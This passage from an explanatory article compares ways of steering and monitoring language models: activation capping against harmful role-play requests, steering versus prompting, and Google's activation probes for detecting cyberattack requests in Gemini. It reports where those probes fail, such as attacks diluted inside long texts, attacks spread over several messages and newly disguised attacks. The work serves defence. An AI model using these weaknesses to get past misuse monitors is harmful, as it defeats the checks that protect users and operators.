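If τ is 5 and a token's position, h · v, is 3, the minimum is −2, so the software adds 2 × v and moves the position up to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The software applies this rule in only 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

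The researchers tested capping on requests that give the model a harmful role to play. It cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. They used these same results to help choose the best of many settings, so the benefit might be smaller on new requests. Before capping, between 65% and 89% of these requests produced harmful answers, depending on the model, so even after a 60% cut at least a quarter would still do so. None of the models was a leading commercial one, and the researchers had switched off Qwen's written reasoning.

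### Steering compared with prompting

Capping intervenes only when the activations leave their usual range. Most steering methods change the activations at every token, and so far they have done worse than prompting. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different methods could make two small Gemma 2 models bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests. A judge model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that mentioned the bridge but ignored the request scored zero.

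Prompting steered the model best, and fine-tuning came second. But methods that read activations were best at detecting whether a text contained a concept. One of the best and simplest detectors takes the model's average activations for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it. Adding this difference to the activations steered the model less well than a prompt did.

*AxBench* also found poor results for sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features without labelled examples. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), however, argues that such features can outperform simple baselines. Its tests used one of the same Gemma models.

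Steering can also cause damage that a test of its main effect does not measure. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the two Gemma 2 models and measured side effects on knowledge, maths, safety, bias and other qualities. No steering method had a stronger effect than the better of the two prompting methods without causing more side effects. Side effects usually grew as the researchers increased the steering strength.

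In one of Heyman and Vandeputte's comparisons, the strongest steering method was one they designed to imitate a written instruction. In the smaller model, it raised the concept score by 1.31 points out of 2, compared with 0.96 for prompting. But it lowered the relevance of the answers by 0.48 points, while prompting lowered it by only 0.11.

The effect of a prompt also carried over better to other languages. Yang and colleagues repeated their English test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Prompting kept all of the overall gain it had in English, the imitation method kept 92%, and adding a simple difference of averages kept 46%.

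These studies are about adding a concept to an answer, unlike the small steering test in *OffTopicEval*, which is about declining a request. Still, an operator who can already write a prompt has little reason to expect better results from steering alone.

### Probes in Google's Gemini

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. They also cite work from 2025 and 2026 by Cunningham and others at Anthropic, which found that probes are a promising way to detect misuse and need little compute. Google's probes look for cyberattacks, not for requests outside an operator's subject. But the researchers compared them with an external check, a separate Gemini model that reads and classifies each request. The table shows error rates in percent for a simple averaging probe, the improved probe selected for further experiments,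 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Type of request | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, wrongly flagged | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary and very long, wrongly flagged | 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| Harmless security question, wrongly flagged | 11.41 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Short attack, missed | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Attack within a very long text, missed | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
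| Attack spread over several messages, missed | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Attack in a known disguise, missed | 70.48 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Attack in a newly written disguise, missed | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

The averaging probe, trained only on shorter requests, missed nearly every attack in very long texts, largely because averaging dilutes the high scores of a short attack. Suppose a customer pastes a router log of 990 tokens that score −1 each, followed by an essay request of 10 tokens that score 5 each. The average is −0.94, which corresponds to a probability of 28%, so the essay request gets through. The selected probe instead averages over every stretch of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest result, which here is 5, or a probability of 99%.

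But looking for the highest score makes false alarms more likely in long texts. If each stretch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, a text with 1,000 independent stretches has about a 10% chance of at least one. One probe of this general kind wrongly flagged 13.55% of the long ordinary requests. Training on long texts also works, but it was 22 times as expensive.

The comparison does not match false-alarm rates. The researchers set the probes' thresholds to minimise a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on an ordinary request counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The row on short attacks comes closest to an equal comparison, since the probe and Flash missed the same share. Flash had fewer false alarms on ordinary requests and the probe had fewer on harmless security questions, so neither was better overall. The probe did much better than Flash on known disguises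 but much worse on new ones, which is a serious concern for an operator who expects inventive users.

The paper states in one passage that a probe outperformed all the language models, but in its main table Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) have lower weighted errors than every probe. The probes' clear advantage is cost, which was more than 10,000 times lower than a language model's. The researchers also tested a combination in which a probe classifies clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Flash. With about 8% of requests going to Flash, the combination had a lower measured error than either alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

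### The cost to an operator

The router maker would gain less from this saving than Google does. A small off-topic classifier like the one from Singapore is already fast and cheap to run, and it works with any answering model. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so the company has to collect new activations and refit the probe whenever it switches to a newer model.

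A company that uses a closed model depends on whatever probes the provider runs, and a provider that looks for cyberattacks has no reason to stop the model from writing school essays.

Like a text classifier, a probe needs labelled examples. The IBM results suggest that a hundred or so might be enough to start with, but the examples would have to resemble what customers send. Google's security experts labelled many of its examples, but its probes still had trouble with new kinds of input. For the router maker, such inputs might include pasted error logs, questions in another language or the first questions about a new router.

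Neither the IBM study nor the Google study compared a probe with an external check at the same rate of false refusals. The router maker would have to run that comparison on its own customers' messages to find out whether a probe is worth the effort.
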